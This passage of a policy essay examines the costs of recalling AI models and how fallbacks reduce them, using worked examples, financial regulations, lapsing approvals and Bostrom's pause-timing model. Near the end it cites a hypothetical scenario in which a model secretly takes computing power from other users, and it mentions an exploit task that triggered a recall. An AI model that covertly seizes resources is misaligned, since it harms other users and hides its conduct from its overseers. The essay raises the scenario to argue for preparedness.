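- With a rehearsed manual procedure, they process 2,000 a day for two days while trained staff come in, then 6,000 a day.
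- With a tested second model, they process 2,000 on the first day while they switch over, then 9,000 a day.
- Each day of delay costs a claimant $0.50.

With no fallback, the backlog grows by 8,000 claims a day and reaches 240,000. When the model returns, the office can reduce the backlog by only 2,000 a day, so it needs another 120 days to catch up. The total delay is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 240{,}000 \times (30+120) = 18 \text{ million claim-days},$$

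where one claim-day is one claim waiting for one day. The same method gives the other two columns.

| | No fallback | Rehearsed manual procedure | Tested second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims waiting on day 30 | 240,000 | 128,000 | 37,000 |
| Further days to clear them | 120 | 64 | 19 |
| Total delay (claim-days) | 18 million | 6.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Cost of the delay | $9.0 million | $3.1 million | $0.5 million |

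Without a fallback, a one-month recall disrupts refunds for five months. The length of the disruption depends heavily on spare capacity. If the office could process only 10,500 claims a day with its model, it would need 480 days to clear the backlog. The example leaves out overtime, fraud and any mistakes the substitute makes.

The second model saves the public $8.5 million in each recall. If it costs $1 million a year to test and keep ready, it is worth having when the chance of a recall is above about 12% a year. The head of the tax office may reasonably think the chance is lower and decide not to pay. But a fallback also helps the minister who has to order the recall, because 37,000 people waiting for money are a smaller political problem than 240,000. The tax office has little reason to count that benefit, which is an argument for making fallbacks compulsory.

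### Rules for critical services

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires a firm that relies on an outside technology supplier for an important function to have a tested plan for leaving that supplier. This includes AI suppliers, so a bank that uses Claude for an important function needs an exit plan for Claude.

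DORA also lets European authorities directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. They named the first on 18 November 2025, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable.

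Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. Its regulators began overseeing Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies on 13 July 2026. These suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, while banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). A parliamentary committee had urged the government to designate both AI and cloud providers (Financial Institutions News, 2026), but the first list includes no specialist AI developer. HM Treasury expects each designation to take around six months (*Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties*, 2024), so a developer that regulators recommended today might not come under the regime until mid-2027.

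These regimes mainly try to keep services running, whereas a recall deliberately stops one. Oversight that makes an AI supplier more reliable could make banks more dependent on it, because a bank that never sees its supplier fail has less reason to keep alternatives. The exit plans are the most useful part for a recall, as long as banks test them with real work.

DORA lets national authorities order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier as a last resort. The authorities must first consider whether the suspension would put a firm's operations at risk. This gives a bank a legal argument against suspension unless it has a good fallback.

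Regulators may also struggle to control foreign suppliers. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' power over cloud providers could be limited, even though the Dora list includes some EU subsidiaries. Neither regime covers hospitals or tax offices, which would need their own rules.

### Regular work without AI

People can keep a skill by using it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because heavy use of autopilots could erode their skills. The US Naval Academy began teaching navigation by the stars again in 2015, in case satellite navigation failed.

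The tax office could do something similar by working without its model for one day a month. At 6,000 claims, it would fall 4,000 behind and need two days to catch up, but it would find out each month whether the manual procedure still worked. One day a month probably isn't enough to preserve difficult skills. In the model by Park and colleagues, people have to do 40% of their tasks without AI to keep more than half of their capability.

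Managers will be tempted to cancel these practice days when work is busy, and a firm that keeps them up may lose business to one that doesn't. An employer could reduce the cost by having only a few staff practise, but it might then have too few people able to work without AI during a long recall. A professional body could make the practice days a condition of everyone's licence, as long as it checks that people don't quietly use AI on them.

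### Recall terms agreed in advance

Many service contracts promise that a system will be available for a minimum share of the time. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so a month-long recall would break it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such promises can pressure a developer to restore a dangerous model. They recommend making exceptions for emergencies and settling refunds beforehand so that their cost doesn't discourage a recall.

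These terms may also make customers less angry. Customers who sign up under them have been warned that the provider can withdraw the service for safety reasons, unlike the GPT-4o users who lost their model without notice in 2025. But the warning helps little if nobody reads it, and customers who do read it still lose the service. A loosely worded exception could also let a developer drop an unprofitable product and claim safety was the reason.

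A government could put similar terms in a permit, stating who can order a recall, what evidence they need and what the developer must do to restore the service. Anthropic had to negotiate the terms of Fable 5's return while the model was offline. A permit could have settled some of those terms before the release, though it can't cover every possible fault.

### Approvals that lapse

A government has to act to withdraw a permanent approval of an AI service, whereas an approval that expires after two years ends unless the government renews it. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 45 want to end the approval, 40 want to keep it and 15 abstain. If passing a law either way takes 51 votes, neither side has enough, so a permanent approval would continue and a temporary one would lapse at the end of its term.

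Temporary approvals make businesses less certain that they can keep using an AI service, so some will invest less in it. This is partly the purpose, because a firm that might lose the service has a reason to keep its old forms and some of its clerks. But the uncertainty also discourages useful investment, such as adapting a model for a rare disease.

Reviews can turn into routine renewals. The EU approves pesticides for limited periods, and its approval of glyphosate, a weedkiller that many farmers use, was due to run out in December 2022. The scientific review was late, so the European Commission extended the approval for a year. In 2023 member countries could not reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. If an AI law allows extensions whenever a review is late, companies that want to keep selling their models have little reason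 to hurry.

### Pausing only training

A training pause doesn't disrupt users, but it lets them keep reorganising their work around the models they have. If a fault appeared in one of those models three years into the pause, recalling it could be harder than at the start. A government that pauses training would therefore still need to require fallbacks for the models it leaves running.

### If the fallback has the same flaw

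A second model doesn't help if it is dangerous in the same way as the first. Anthropic found that eight other models could carry out the exploit task that had led to Fable 5's recall. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions sharing a model can all fail together. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports a similar finding from European Central Bank research on finance, that the same technology could expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

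In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly takes computing power from its other users. The developer shuts it down and won't replace it with any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same. Customers whose only fallback was the earlier model would have no model to use in the meantime.

The tax office can allow for this. Suppose there is a 40% chance that its second model shares the fault and has to be withdrawn too. The average delay in a recall would then be

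$$0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.4 \times 18 = 7.8 \text{ million claim-days},$$

which is worse than the 6.1 million with the manual procedure. The second model is the better choice only if the chance of a shared fault is below about 30%. With both fallbacks, the average delay falls to about 3 million. An office that can afford only one should first find out how similar the two models are, including whether one company trained both. Even models from different companies can share weaknesses.

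### If recalls become too easy

A government that can recall a model without upsetting many people may do so carelessly or for political reasons, which is a serious danger. Critics already thought the June 2026 order was an overreaction, and the Pentagon's order to stop using Claude had nothing to do with a fault in the model.

Eighteen recalls with a tested second model would delay the tax office's claimants about as much in total as one recall without any fallback. Claimants could therefore be better off even if many of the recalls proved unnecessary. But repeated recalls would reduce developers' sales and could make the public ignore a warning that mattered.

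A government can make recalls less harmful to users without making them easier for officials to order. It could publish its reasons for each recall, as far as security allows, and let the order expire after two weeks unless an independent panel confirms it. The panel would need experts ready to start at once, since otherwise the order could expire before the panel decides, and a dangerous model could return.

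O'Brien and colleagues describe a related system in medical research. When a participant in a Covid-19 trial fell ill, the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial. The board then investigated, and regulators decided whether to accept its advice on restarting. The system separates the quick decision to stop from the slower decision to resume, but it can be cumbersome. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

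### Restricting early or pausing late

Precautions can hurt people who need a service now. If an AI model would prevent two deaths a month at a hospital, making the hospital wait six weeks while it tests a fallback would result in three preventable deaths. The hospital could instead start using the model at once and finish the test within a year. It would be poorly prepared for a recall during that year, but for such a useful model the risk may well be worth taking.

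Some people would release AI widely, learn from its use, and pause later if a danger becomes clear. OpenAI argued in 2023 that gradual releases give people and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt. Widespread use also uncovers faults that tests miss, and an early restriction may block the benefits of a service that was never dangerous.

Whether this works depends on the government being able to stop later. Suppose that keeping a new service off the market costs $20 billion in lost benefits. If the government allows it, there is a 30% chance that it proves dangerous and does $10 billion of harm before anyone notices. Withdrawing it then costs $30 billion, and leaving it running costs $200 billion. If $b$ is the chance that the government backs down, the expected cost of allowing the service, in billions of dollars, is

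$$0.3 \times \left[10 + 30(1-b) + 200b\right] = 12 + 51b.$$

Allowing the service is better as long as $b$, the chance that the government backs down, is below about 16%. Between an eighth and a third of fuel subsidy reforms ended in open reversal, so if those rates applied to AI, either choice could be better. If fallbacks reduced the cost of withdrawal from $30 billion to $10 billion, allowing the service would be better for $b$ up to about 25%. People who want to release AI first and restrict it later therefore have a good reason to support fallbacks.

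Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a different case for pausing late. Bostrom, a philosopher, considers only the interests of people alive today, who will mostly die of disease and ageing unless a superintelligent AI finds cures. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die in the meantime. In a simple version of the model, the launch date that gives people the longest lives on average is

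$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

years away. Here $p_0$ is the risk of catastrophe from launching now, $r$ is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With Bostrom's death rates, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months if the initial risk is 20%, but more than nine years if it is 50%.

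Bostrom then supposes that safety work speeds up once the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI) exist, because researchers can study them directly. He assumes progress is fastest in the first weeks or months and remains fast for perhaps another year. In many of these scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully.

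According to the paper, a pause can also come too early. People may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would do more good, much as a failed attempt at subsidy reform can make the next attempt harder. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden and riskier jump in capability when it ends.

The pause Bostrom describes would come late in development but before general use, so people would not yet depend on the new system. The paper doesn't discuss users' dependence, and it gives little support to waiting until a dangerous system is part of everyday life.

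The case for speed also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and including them could justify much longer delays. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

A pause before release also can't reveal every danger. O'Brien and colleagues expect some risks to appear only when a model is exposed to real users, attackers and other software, or when someone finds a way to make it more capable. Developers would then have to correct or recall a model that people already use.
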